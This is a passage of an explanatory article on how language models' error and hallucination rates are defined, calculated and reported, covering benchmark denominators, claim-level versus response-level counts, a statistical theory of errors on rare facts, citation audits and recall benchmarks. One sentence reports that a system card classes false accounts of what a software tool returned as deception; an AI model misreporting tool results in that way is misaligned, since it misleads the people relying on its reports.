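# How error rates of language models vary across task types and how evaluations should report them

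## What counts as an error and how an error rate is calculated

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one word or part of a word at a time, what comes next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on language models, and people use them to answer questions, summarize documents and write software. Some of what these models write is false, but it is hard to give a single figure for how much. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports an error rate below 1% for one model in five subject areas, including tax, law and current news. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), published three months earlier, reports a rate of 75% for another model on a test of short factual questions. The models, questions and tools all differed, and the two percentages may not count the same thing.

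A model learns facts from its training data, a huge body of text from the web and other sources. In the first stage of training, it learns to predict the next word of that text, and as OpenAI points out, no statement in the text is labeled true or false. A reasoning model is trained further to produce a long stretch of working before it replies. Many models can also search the web and use the results to write their answers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that 88.0% of the model's answers to a sample of ChatGPT queries were free of errors without search, and 93.9% with it.

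A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the replies. The answer key is the list of reference answers, and the grader is the person, program or model that marks the replies.

### Four outcomes, and the word "hallucination"

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall, illustrates its marking scheme with a question about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct. "25" is partly correct because it is accurate but less detailed than required. "28.0" is wrong. A reply that the model can't be certain without checking a source is an abstention.

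Some answers don't fit clearly into one of these outcomes, and the rules for classifying them affect every rate calculated later. The grader in that test must mark "1.5" wrong if the answer key gives a software version as "1.5.0". It must also record an abstention when a model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but then offers two names, one of them correct. OpenAI uses only three categories (accurate responses, errors and abstentions), so a partly correct answer has to be counted as one of these.

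Whether an answer is wrong depends on its content, not on how confidently it is stated. A model can give a false value as fact ("the value is 28.0") or with a warning ("it might be around 28, but you should check"). A confident error is a false statement given as fact with no sign of doubt. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) propose reserving the word "hallucination" for confident errors, because a false answer with a suitable warning is a hypothesis the reader can check. They add that hedging every answer does not help. A model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and gets 60% of them right is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right, but its reader still can't tell which answers are wrong.

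A fabrication is a confident error that invents something, such as a court case, a software function or the result of a test that nobody ran. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a "Parisian Tiger" that hunters supposedly wiped out in 1885. Giving the wrong year for a real animal's extinction would be a confident error but not a fabrication. Published results don't report even this narrower category under a consistent heading. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 card has a section on hallucinations, but it lists fabricated facts and citations under deception, along with false accounts of what a software tool returned. An invented citation could therefore count towards either the hallucination rate or the deception rate in the same document.

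Most of the literature uses "hallucination" more loosely. OpenAI defines it as "plausible but false statements". *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) also treats incorrectness and plausibility as the two central dimensions, but notes that researchers have variously measured incorrectness against a source text, the real world or an instruction. The benchmark *HalluLens* (2025) separates hallucination from factual accuracy entirely. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) observes that the definition a benchmark adopts determines what it measures.

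### Errors of fact, of reasoning and against a document

A factual error is a claim that conflicts with facts about the world. A reasoning error is a wrong conclusion drawn from correct facts. For example, a model may correctly state the number of days in March but give the date 30 days after 15 March as 16 April instead of 14 April. A reply fails to follow a supplied document when it does not match the text the user provided. In the taxonomy's example, an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but a summary claims that the regulator rejected it.

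A sentence in a summary can be faithful to its source but factually wrong, or the reverse. If an article gives the wrong year for an event, a faithful summary repeats the factual error. If the summary adds a true detail that the article lacks, the addition is unfaithful to the article but is not a factual error.

Studies differ on whether that second case is an error. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested systems that retrieve passages of law and have a model write an answer from them. Their main rate counts a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicts it or fails to support it, while their strict rate counts only contradictions. For one system answering questions on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the main rate was 5.6% of claims and the strict rate 1.5%. The strict figures need some caution because several systems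 have a strict rate above their main rate on the study's French civil-law questions, which could not happen if the strict count were a subset of the main count.

Real conversations contain a mix of error types. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) examined 800 exchanges between real users and 25 models and found hallucinations in 251. Of these, 157 conflicted with facts, 85 with what the user had supplied and 9 with earlier parts of the conversation. The scheme has no category for faulty reasoning, yet no topic had a higher hallucination rate than math and number problems, at 60%. At least some of the errors classed as factual were presumably calculation mistakes.

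### Three rates from the same results

Once a grader has sorted the replies, the evaluator has to choose a denominator for the error rate. Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *p* the number of partly correct answers, *w* the number of wrong answers and *a* the number of abstentions. Three fractions are in common use, all with *w* as the numerator.

Suppose two models are asked the same 100 questions. Model A gets 80 right, gets 12 wrong, and declines 8. Model B gets 40 right, gets 15 wrong, and declines 45. Neither gives a partly correct answer.

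| Rate | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong share of all questions | *w* / (*c* + *p* + *w* + *a*) | 12/100 = 12% | 15/100 = 15% |
| Wrong share of attempts | *w* / (*c* + *p* + *w*) | 12/92 = 13% | 15/55 = 27% |
| Wrong share of non-correct replies | *w* / (*p* + *w* + *a*) | 12/20 = 60% | 15/60 = 25% |

Model A does better than Model B on the first two rates but much worse on the third. This is because A gave wrong answers to 12 of the 20 questions it didn't get right, while B gave wrong answers to only 15 of its 60 and declined the other 45.

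The share of all questions answered wrongly is useful to someone who plans to run a large batch through the model and wants to know how many false answers to expect. The share of attempted answers that are wrong gives a reader the chance that an answer they already have is wrong. The share of non-correct replies that are wrong measures how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it doesn't have the right one. This is useful to a company that needs the model to flag hard questions so that it can pass them to a human expert.

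The third rate is easy to misread because it doesn't show how often a model fails to give the right answer. A model with 99 right answers and one wrong one scores 100%, while a model with no right answers, 10 wrong ones and 90 abstentions scores 10%. The denominator also covers different questions for each model, and the 20 that A didn't answer correctly may well be harder than the 60 that B didn't.

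None of the three rates directly measures how useful a model is, either. Yona and colleagues note that a model can avoid every hallucination by refusing to answer whenever it is unsure, so they want overall accuracy reported alongside accuracy on attempted questions. How heavily a test should penalize wrong answers is a separate scoring question.

The three error rates often rank models the same way. The 75% at the start of this section is the share of questions that o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, got wrong on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. It got 24% right and declined 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong, got 22% right and declined 52%. These figures imply that wrong answers made up 76% of o4-mini's attempts and 54% of GPT-5-thinking-mini's, and 99% and 33% of their non-correct replies. GPT-5-thinking-mini therefore has the lower error rate on all three measures,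 although its accuracy is two points lower.

The names cause more confusion than the formulas. OpenAI uses "rate of hallucination" for the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. *KGHaluBench* (2026) leaves abstentions out of the denominator, so its hallucination rate is the share of attempted questions answered wrongly. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of Artificial Analysis' recall test, uses the same name for the share of non-correct replies that are wrong. Model A's hallucination rate could therefore be reported as 12%, 13% or 60%.

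### Counting claims or counting responses

The discussion so far applies to single questions with one short answer. A response of several paragraphs may contain dozens of factual claims, so errors can be counted by claim or by response. The claim-level error rate is the share of claims that are false, and the response-level error rate is the share of responses that contain at least one false claim.

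The second can be far higher than the first. If each claim has a probability *q* of being false, and errors fall independently, the chance that a response with *n* claims contains at least one falsehood is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If *q* is 1%, a response with one claim has a 1% chance of containing an error. That chance rises to 18% with 20 claims, 39% with 50, and 63% with 100, even though the model is equally reliable on each claim.

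Errors cluster in some answers instead of occurring independently. Das and colleagues tested systems on GDPR questions, and the best one, built on GPT-5, had a claim-level error rate of 1.5% and averaged 17.9 claims per answer. The formula, which assumes independence, predicts errors in about 24% of answers, but the study found them in 20.1%. Clustering explains part of the difference. Of 149 answers, 119 had no hallucinated claims, 15 had exactly one and 15 had two or more. Errors also clustered in *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a much smaller study of questions about supplied documents. Google's Gemini averaged four hallucinations per faulty response in that study, though there were only four such responses.

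A response-level error rate can completely hide a difference in claim-level accuracy between models whose answers differ in length. When Das and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with Mixtral, an older open model, and kept the same retrieval method, the claim-level rate rose to 3.4%. The response-level rate stayed at 20.1% because Mixtral's answers were shorter, averaging 10.1 claims. A lawyer who forwards the whole answer to a client is equally likely to pass on an error with either system, but one who relies on a single sentence is better off with GPT-5.

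OpenAI usually publishes both rates but doesn't always define them the same way. In a 2025 OpenAI chart, 4.5% of claims by GPT-5's reasoning version are incorrect and 4.8% of its responses contain an error, with about 7.5 claims per response. The formula would predict errors in about 29% of responses. Most of that gap probably arises because the response-level figure counts only *major* incorrect claims. OpenAI's later *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) counts responses with any factual error, so the two response-level figures aren't comparable. The unit can even change within one benchmark. *HalluHard* (2026) samples individual claims in most of its subject areas but flags whole responses in coding, where a function that looks invented may be defined elsewhere in the same reply.

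### How often the model errs, and how often anyone can tell

Every error rate so far assumes that someone has spotted the model's errors, but a model may err more often than anyone can tell.

OpenAI's researchers asked a popular chatbot for the title of Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and it produced three different titles, all wrong. Kalai, one of the researchers, knew the real title, so the errors were obvious. Someone who didn't know it and asked only once would have seen one plausible title and had no reason to doubt it.

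The rate at which people notice errors is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors they catch. Suppose a model writes 100 short programs and 100 summaries of local history, and 20 of each contain an error. Programmers catch 18 of the faulty programs because the code won't run, while readers catch 4 of the faulty summaries. The model's error rate is 20% on both tasks, but counting complaints would make it look more than four times worse at programming.

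Some published tests use only conversations in which users noticed an error. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, reports hallucinations on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. OpenAI warns that error rates on such a set are much higher than in ordinary use, which is surely right. But the set may also contain very few errors of the kinds that users miss.

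Automatic grading makes it possible to check more answers, but the error count still depends on what the graders detect. OpenAI used other models to find errors in GPT-5.2's answers and acknowledged that those models may also make mistakes. The 6.1% error rate with search on is therefore the share of answers in which the graders found an error, and the true share could be higher or lower. Yona and colleagues expect users to find checking harder as models produce more sophisticated work. If they are right, a fall in reported errors could mean that models are making fewer mistakes or that people are catching fewer of them.

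## Why models err more on rare facts than on regular patterns

OpenAI's researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because Kalai was born in autumn. Each reply was a correctly formatted date, so the model had learned how people write dates but not when Kalai was born.

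Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give a statistical explanation for this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, first posted as a preprint in September 2025. It concerns base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't yet had the further training that turns them into chatbots. The argument assumes that the training text contains no errors, to show that a model would write falsehoods even if it were trained only on true text. Real training text contains many errors, and models repeat some of them, so real error rates should be higher than the theory's minimum.

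### Writing a true statement and recognizing one

Kalai and colleagues compare generating text with an easier task they call Is-It-Valid, in which a program called a classifier labels one statement at a time as valid or an error. Half of the statements are valid and come from the same source as the training text. The other half are picked at random from all plausible errors, each equally likely.

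Any language model can do this job, because it gives a probability to every statement it could write. Let *V* be the number of valid statements and *E* the number of plausible errors. The model's verdict on a statement is "valid" if it gives that statement a probability above 1/*E*, and "error" if not. The misclassification rate, err_iiv, is the share of verdicts that are wrong, and tossing a coin would give 1/2. The generation error rate, err, is the share of the model's own output that is false. The theorem links the two:

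err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − *V*/*E* − δ

The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. It compares how often the model writes the statements it rates above the threshold with how often those statements occur in the source.

The factor of two comes from the design of the test. Errors fill half of the test and are all equally common, so each of the *E* errors makes up 1/(2*E*) of it. The model accepts a statement only if it writes that statement with a probability above 1/*E*. For any false statement the model accepts, this probability is more than twice the statement's share of the test.

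The model can also wrongly reject a true statement. If 10% of the source's text consists of statements the model rates below the threshold, then 10% of a calibrated model's output also falls below it. At most *V* true statements fall below the threshold, each with a probability of at most 1/*E*, so little of that output can be true and the rest must be errors.

Is-It-Valid is easy for spelling because a short set of rules covers many words, but no rule connects people's names to their birthdays. Horokh and Rizzo (2026) describe this difference using the VC dimension in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai. The VC dimension measures how many cases a family of rules can fit, whatever the right answers are. Birthdays have a higher VC dimension than grammar because any assignment of dates to people is possible, so learning some people's birthdays doesn't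 help with anyone else's.

In this theory, models can also err on a pattern if they represent it badly. Language models read text in chunks called tokens, and the word DEEPSEEK may reach the model as D, EEP, SEE and K. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in the word. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled it out letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

### What birthdays seen once reveal

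To get a number from the theorem, Kalai and colleagues consider an extreme case with no pattern. Every question has one correct answer, chosen at random, and no answer gives a clue about any other. "I don't know" also counts as valid. The singleton rate, *sr*, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the total number of training examples.

Suppose the training data contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 80 million are about people who appear repeatedly, such as Einstein, and the other 20 million are each about someone who appears once, perhaps in an obituary. The singleton rate is the share of statements about people who appear once, which here is 20%. If the 80 million repeated statements covered 5 million people, 80% of the people would appear once, but the singleton rate would still be 20%.

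The model may know all 20 million of the birthdays that appear only once in the data, but we can use them to estimate how many birthdays are missing from it. Alan Turing worked out that the share of a sample made up of things seen once is a good estimate of the chance that the next thing will be new. If a birdwatcher has made 100 sightings, and 20 were of species seen only once, there is about a one in five chance that the next sighting will be a new species.

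In the same way, about 20% of further birthday statements from this source would concern people whose birthdays the model has never read. A calibrated base model gives dates for such people as often as the source does, but has no information about which dates are correct. Because the model's output can't depend on a birthday it never saw, the proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* treats the true date as if it were chosen after training. The classifier therefore does no better than chance on these people, and doubling its misclassification rate of 1/2 gives the model an error rate of nearly 100% on them. Since they account for about 20% of the model's birthday statements, about 20% of those statements are errors.

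The full bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ *sr* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *N* is the number of training examples and *E* is the number of wrong answers to a question, which is 364 for a birthday. With 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the two middle terms subtract 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so the guaranteed minimum is 18.0%. Kalai and colleagues round this up slightly to "at least 20%". With a million examples, the minimum would drop to 7.7%, because the estimate of what is missing becomes less certain.

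The supplement also describes a calibrated model that does about as well as the theory allows. It memorizes every birthday it has seen and picks a random date for the rest, which gives an error rate of about 19.9%, so the bound can't be much higher. Capitals of countries, by contrast, appear many times in training data. Their singleton rate is close to zero, so the bound doesn't guarantee any errors, and models rarely get them wrong. According to Kalai and colleagues, experiments by Miao and Kearns (2026) largely confirm the relationship between singletons, calibration and errors.

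### When many answers are acceptable

The correction term *V*/*E* accounts for lucky guesses. If many of the plausible answers are right, a model that picks one at random will often be right.

The table applies the theorem to three questions. In each case, the model has no information about the answer and spreads its probability evenly over the options. Every option then falls below the threshold, so the model rejects them all, err_iiv is 1/2 and δ is 0.

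| Question | Valid answers | Plausible errors | *V*/*E* | Guaranteed error rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person's birthday | 1 | 364 | 0.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| A date on which a band played, if it played 73 nights that year | 73 | 292 | 25% | 75% | 80% |
| A month with 31 days | 7 | 5 | 140% | None | 42% |

The bound is almost exact for the birthday. For the month it falls below zero and guarantees nothing. The model still gets 42% of the months wrong, so a weak bound doesn't imply a low error rate.

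Longer answers fit the theory less well. For a prompt such as "write a biography", OpenAI's preprint counts the whole response as an error if it contains any falsehood, which gives a response-level error rate. There are countless valid biographies, but probably far more that contain a mistake, so the correction may still be small. The theorem ignores how many errors a response contains, though the preprint acknowledges that it would be natural to consider this.

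### Chatbots, and objections to the theory

The inequality holds for any language model, but it is informative only when δ is small. The first stage of training tends to make δ small because it penalizes the model according to how little probability it gave to the real text. If the model produced its favored statements too often or too rarely overall, scaling their probabilities down or up would reduce the penalty, so training shouldn't settle there.

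Further training has other goals, and Santosh Vempala, a co-author of OpenAI's paper, noted in a talk that it reduces both hallucination and calibration. As calibration worsens, δ grows and the guaranteed minimum error rate shrinks, possibly to zero. The theorem therefore sets no firm minimum for a chatbot such as GPT-5-thinking-mini, which often declines to answer. The inequality also holds for a model that can look up the birthday on the web, but it need not set a firm minimum there either.

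A model that always replies "I don't know" never errs. Horokh and Rizzo find that its δ is close to 1, so the bound holds only trivially. A model that only repeats its training data never errs either. In the birthday example, it would give no answers about the missing 20%, so its δ would be about 20%, which would cancel the bound. OpenAI uses a similar example to dispute the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. A database of questions and answers with a calculator attached would not hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else. On this view, errors are inevitable only for base models.

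Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examine whether calibration causes the errors, starting from an earlier version of the theory that Kalai and Vempala published in 2024. They show that if a model gives any probability to statements outside its training data, it will very probably give some to falsehoods, whether or not it is calibrated. Giving up calibration therefore doesn't prevent errors unless the model also stops generating new statements. Under its basic assumptions, the 2024 bound became uninformative for a large enough collection of text, which left open the possibility that a bigger collection would end hallucination. Das and Srivastava's bound still holds for large collections, so more data doesn't fix the problem by itself.

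Das and Srivastava's result assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for arithmetic, where a model can work out a sum it has never seen. The framework also defines truth only by the source, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates, by definition, whenever it writes something that Wikipedia lacks. They accept that leaving out prompts and assuming error-free data are significant simplifications, but they expect the conclusions to hold or get stronger in realistic settings. Given these limits, the result supports the claim about rare facts much better than any general claim about errors.

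The conclusion also depends on the task. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) builds on a model in which an algorithm receives an endless stream of examples and only has to produce new valid strings, without matching how often each one appears in the source. There, if the list of possible languages is countable, some algorithm makes only a finite number of errors.

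Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that rarity does not easily explain why models are notorious for inventing references. Books and articles are mentioned repeatedly on authors' web pages, in CVs and in other papers, so few of them should be singletons. Kalai and colleagues reply that the bound is only a minimum, and that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database. They may be right, but papers also differ greatly in how often they are mentioned. If rarity matters, models should invent more references in fields that the training data covers thinly.

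### Invented references in four fields

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) tested this with ten models from six companies, all without search. The prompts covered about 100 topics in four fields. Some asked for the most important papers on a topic and others for significant advances from 2020 to 2025, with an instruction to list at least eight papers and cite only those the model was confident existed. Another set gave the model a list of papers and asked it to choose five. Naser ran each prompt three times.

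Software then looked up all 69,557 citations in three databases of scholarly papers. It scored each match from 0 to 100, mostly on the title, and counted citations that scored below 80 as hallucinated.

| Field | Citations counted as hallucinated |
|---|---|
| Natural language processing (NLP) and AI | 26.6% |
| Biomedicine | 39.4% |
| Climate and environmental science | 41.8% |
| Structural engineering | 50.1% |

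Naser measures the size of these differences with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). It was 0.193 for the field, 0.236 for the model and 0.115 for whether the prompt asked for important or recent papers. The model therefore mattered somewhat more than the field, and rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Naser left out the largest models and those specialized for reasoning, so these rates aren't a guide to the best current systems.

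Naser classes 58.3% of the "hallucinated" citations, those scoring between 65 and 79, as probably real papers that narrowly missed the cutoff. In a spot check, a model with web search judged 71 of 75 citations in this range to be genuine. Only 6% of the hallucinated citations bore no detectable resemblance to any indexed paper. Lowering the cutoff to 65 would cut the overall hallucination rate from 42% to about 17%. Naser doesn't give rates by field at that cutoff, so the gaps between fields could be much smaller, or the order could change.

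Two other features of the audit make the table hard to interpret. First, the databases may cover some fields better than others. Naser chose one of them partly because it adds papers in computer science and biomedicine, the two fields with the lowest hallucination rates. A real engineering paper that no database lists would count as hallucinated. Second, the rates by field seem to include papers that the models picked from the supplied lists, which takes no recall. This would explain why the rates for important papers (55.0%) and recent papers (74.1%) are well above the overall 42%. If so, the models did considerably worse from memory than the table suggests.

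Naser also found no citations in 3,030 control replies and concludes that models invent references only when asked for them. But the control prompt told the models not to cite anything, so the lack of citations is unsurprising.

Naser attributes the difference between fields to training data. NLP and AI researchers post their work in free preprints and blogs, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals. This explanation is plausible, but the audit doesn't measure how much of each field's literature was in the models' training data.

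Comparisons within fields are more persuasive. All ten models did worse on recent papers than on important ones, which are the papers that other texts mention most. The real papers that models cited had median citation counts of about 360 to 1,130, depending on the model, against 50 to 100 for typical papers in these fields. Naser also describes an experiment by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression, but 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. All of these conditions belong to mental health research, so a difference between fields can't explain the gap.

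### Obscure items and invented ones

*HalluHard* includes a small experiment designed to separate the effect of a question's subject from the effect of its obscurity. The experiment uses 350 short questions about arts, geography, history, research and science, whereas the main benchmark consists of long conversations.

In arts and research, half of the questions are about real but obscure items, such as works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations, and the other half are about items that don't exist. Both halves use the same question templates. One question is about the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by Abir Karmakar, and another is about which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", a made-up work by a made-up artist, Aisha K. Belmonte.

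The models tended to guess about the obscure items and abstain on the invented ones. The researchers suggest that obscure items leave a few traces in the training data, while invented ones leave no consistent trace. A model's training data may include Karmakar's name but not the size of this work. The model then has enough information to make an answer look possible, but not enough to get it right.

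This complicates the idea that models err more the rarer a fact is. A base model does worst on people who never appear in its training data. A chatbot may err less on entirely unfamiliar subjects, because further training has taught it to decline. It is then most likely to err on subjects that barely appear in the data. The theory can accommodate this, since the size of the painting may be missing from the data even when the painter's name is there. But the singleton rate alone wouldn't predict which questions the chatbot declines.

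The researchers also saw no sign that hallucination depended on the domain, but they relied on a chart and did no statistical test. Each group had only 50 questions, so if a model erred about half the time in two groups, chance could produce a gap of nearly 20 points between them, almost twice the gap between biomedicine and structural engineering in Naser's audit. The comparison of obscure with invented items covers only arts and research. In geography, history and science, the questions concern facts that are either extremely obscure or invented, and the researchers don't report separate results for the two.

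### Does the domain matter in itself?

These results could mean that some subjects are inherently harder for language models, or that models make more errors on subjects whose facts appear less often in the training data.

Naser's audit and *HalluHard*'s experiment both fit the second reading, although their results look contradictory. Naser asked for papers in each field without controlling for how well known they were, and found large gaps between fields. *HalluHard*'s questions covered only obscure or invented things, and the gaps seemed to disappear. This is roughly what one would expect if coverage explained most of the difference between fields. The contrast between familiar and unfamiliar mental health conditions is also consistent with this reading.

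In the coding part of *HalluHard*, models also made more errors on rarer material. GPT-5 invented packages or functions in 29% of its responses about Python, which is very widely used, and in 62% of those about Elixir, which is much less common. Nearly all of the 17 model setups made their fewest such errors in Python. The subject is software in both cases, but the questions may not be equally hard, since a less popular language also has fewer real libraries to name.

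The domain itself may also affect error rates. Counting letters is hard for some models because of how they read text, not because the words are rare, and subjects that involve a lot of calculation may have similar problems. For the recall of facts, though, coverage in the training data seems to me a better-supported explanation than the domain. We still lack a test that compares subjects using facts that appear equally often in a model's training data. Without one, an error rate for structural engineering partly reflects which questions the evaluator chose. Models could easily make fewer errors on the properties of common steels than on little-cited NLP papers.

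## Questions with one correct answer

An evaluator can avoid most arguments about marking by asking questions that have a single correct answer, which can be written down before the test. The grader then only has to compare each reply with the answer key, so errors are easy to count. Models may still make many errors on such questions. In one test of this kind in late 2025, GPT-5 answered about half the questions wrong. In another, the weakest of 18 recent models failed almost a third of its attempts at tasks as simple as counting mugs in a picture.

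How often a model errs depends heavily on how it has to get the answer. It must recall some answers, such as which court decided a case, because reasoning can't supply the name. It can work out others from the question itself, such as the third letter of every word in a given sentence. It must read others from an image, such as the number of mugs on a table in a photograph.

### Answers a model has to recall

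SimpleQA, the 2024 test on which o4-mini got 75% of questions wrong, covers many subjects, but people had to write its questions by hand, and the published results combine all the subjects. Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built AA-Omniscience partly to get around these limits. Their test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics.

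An automated agent running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, such as official software documentation, and then revised or discarded them. One draft read "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" Many cases have, so the agent narrowed the question to one that the Privy Council, a London court of appeal for several Commonwealth countries, decided in 2020. It dropped a question about a copper mine's output because it was too ambiguous, and another about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last changed because it tested knowledge of a web page rather than of Python. A question based on a document often has a single answer only in the context of that document, so the agent had to add that context to the question.

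The questions also had to be hard enough that only an expert would know the answer. Jackson and colleagues tested each one on models from many leading companies and used the results to make the final set difficult. They don't give the exact rule, such as how many models had to fail a question before it qualified.

The models answered without search or other tools. The instructions included the topic, a request for only the answer, and a statement that admitting to not knowing was better than giving a wrong answer. The main score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so it ranges from −100 to 100.

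Only three of the 36 models tested at the launch in November 2025 scored above zero. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, with 4.8, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok 4. The other 33 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones, despite the instruction to abstain. The table uses launch figures from Jackson and colleagues, and its last column can be calculated from the other two.

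| Model | Correct | Wrong share of non-correct replies | Wrong share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 answered the same share of questions correctly, but GPT-5 made about ten more errors per 100 questions because it guessed more often. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered less than half as many correctly as either and made the fewest errors of the four. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model like this may work well with a search tool, since it tends to detect when it needs to look something up. They also found that larger models generally answered more questions correctly but did not consistently guess less.

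No model led in every domain. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Grok 4 Fast, a smaller model, came seventh in science but sixteenth overall. Jackson and colleagues conclude that buyers should choose a model by its results in their own field. Their chart of the domains doesn't show whether some fields produce more errors than others, because it scales the scores within each domain from the worst model to the best.

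### Two candidates for the most reliable model

Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1 in October 2026. In early December, it ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum effort setting, first in both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). Effort settings control how much reasoning a model produces before it answers.

The gap between the two figures means that Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. It failed to give a fully correct answer to 21%, and about 57% of those failures were wrong answers rather than abstentions or partly correct answers. Because the published figures are rounded, the true share could be anywhere from 51% to 63%, but it is more than half across that range.

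Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at medium effort, had the lowest rate on that last measure, at 4%. The earlier Gemini 4 Argon, at high effort, also rounds to 4%. Artificial Analysis shows Carbon's accuracy only in a chart, but the other results limit how high it could be. Wrong answers were 4% of Carbon's replies that weren't correct, so they were at most about 4% of all its replies. Fable 5.2, at different settings, has the three best net scores, the lowest of which is 64. Carbon's net score can't be higher than that, so its accuracy is at most about 66%.

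Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.2 gets 79 right and 12 wrong. Carbon gets at most 66 right and at most 4 wrong, and it declines or only partly answers roughly a third or more. Which model is more reliable depends on the user. Someone preparing for a quiz would want Fable 5.2. A pharmacy that passes every unanswered question to a pharmacist might well prefer Carbon, because a wrong answer about a drug could do far more harm than a short wait.

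LFM3-1.7B had the third-lowest rate, at 8%. Judging by its name, it has 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is tiny by current standards. It probably knows few of the answers and has a low rate because it declines most questions.

A model's error rate also depends on its effort setting. Martindale's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) carried a headline in early November calling Carbon the least likely model to hallucinate, according to benchmarks. A few days earlier, the Chinese news report *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Carbon并登顶Artificial Analysis智能指数，Alphabet三季度自由现金流为负* (Huxiu, 2026) had given Carbon's hallucination rate as 11%, against 4% for Argon, without naming a setting. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave its main launch results for high effort, so the 11% probably belongs to that setting. If so, Carbon has two rates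 that differ almost threefold, and only the lower one supports the headline.

Fable 5.2's score of 67 and the winning score of 4.8 a year earlier come from different tests, so they can't be compared directly. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The company removed questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models, along with 600 that it had published and that newer models might have seen in training. It also added new questions, fixed ambiguous or faulty ones, and switched the grader from a Google model to an OpenAI one. Most models score lower on the new version, so progress since 2025 was probably greater than the two scores suggest, but the scores can't be used to measure that progress. Because the tests differ, Fable 5.2's 57% also doesn't show that it guesses more readily than Claude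 4.5 Haiku did at 26%.

### Elementary tasks

A model can fail a recall question because it never learned the fact, but missing knowledge can't explain an error when the prompt contains everything the model needs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark, tested 18 models on 544 such prompts. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Others involve reversing a string of letters, sorting a list or keeping track of an object as it moves. Images accompany 316 of the prompts, and the other 228 are text only.

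The prompts come in 136 families, each with an original and three variants that require the same skill. In one family, the original asks for the color of the second letter of every word in a picture. The variants use new pictures and ask about the third letter, the vowels and the second consonant.

To check that the tasks were easy for people, Kelly and colleagues gave each original to four people who had only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. They kept a family only if at least three of the four got the original right. On the originals they kept, people were right 91% of the time and typically took about a minute. The best models now make mistakes less often than that on a single attempt. One question in the larger pool of candidates was about an event that never happened, and three of the four people answered it with the name of a real treaty.

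### Right once and right every time

Most benchmarks report how often a single attempt succeeds. That rate is of limited use to a company that wants a model to read thousands of delivery notes a day unsupervised, because the company needs the model to succeed every time. Kelly and colleagues therefore ran each prompt six times and calculated several measures from the number of correct attempts, *c*. Below, C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to pick four attempts from *n*, so C(6, 4) is 15.

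| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | *c* / 6 | Chance that one attempt is correct |
| pass@4 | 1 − C(6 − *c*, 4) / C(6, 4) | Chance that at least one of four attempts is correct |
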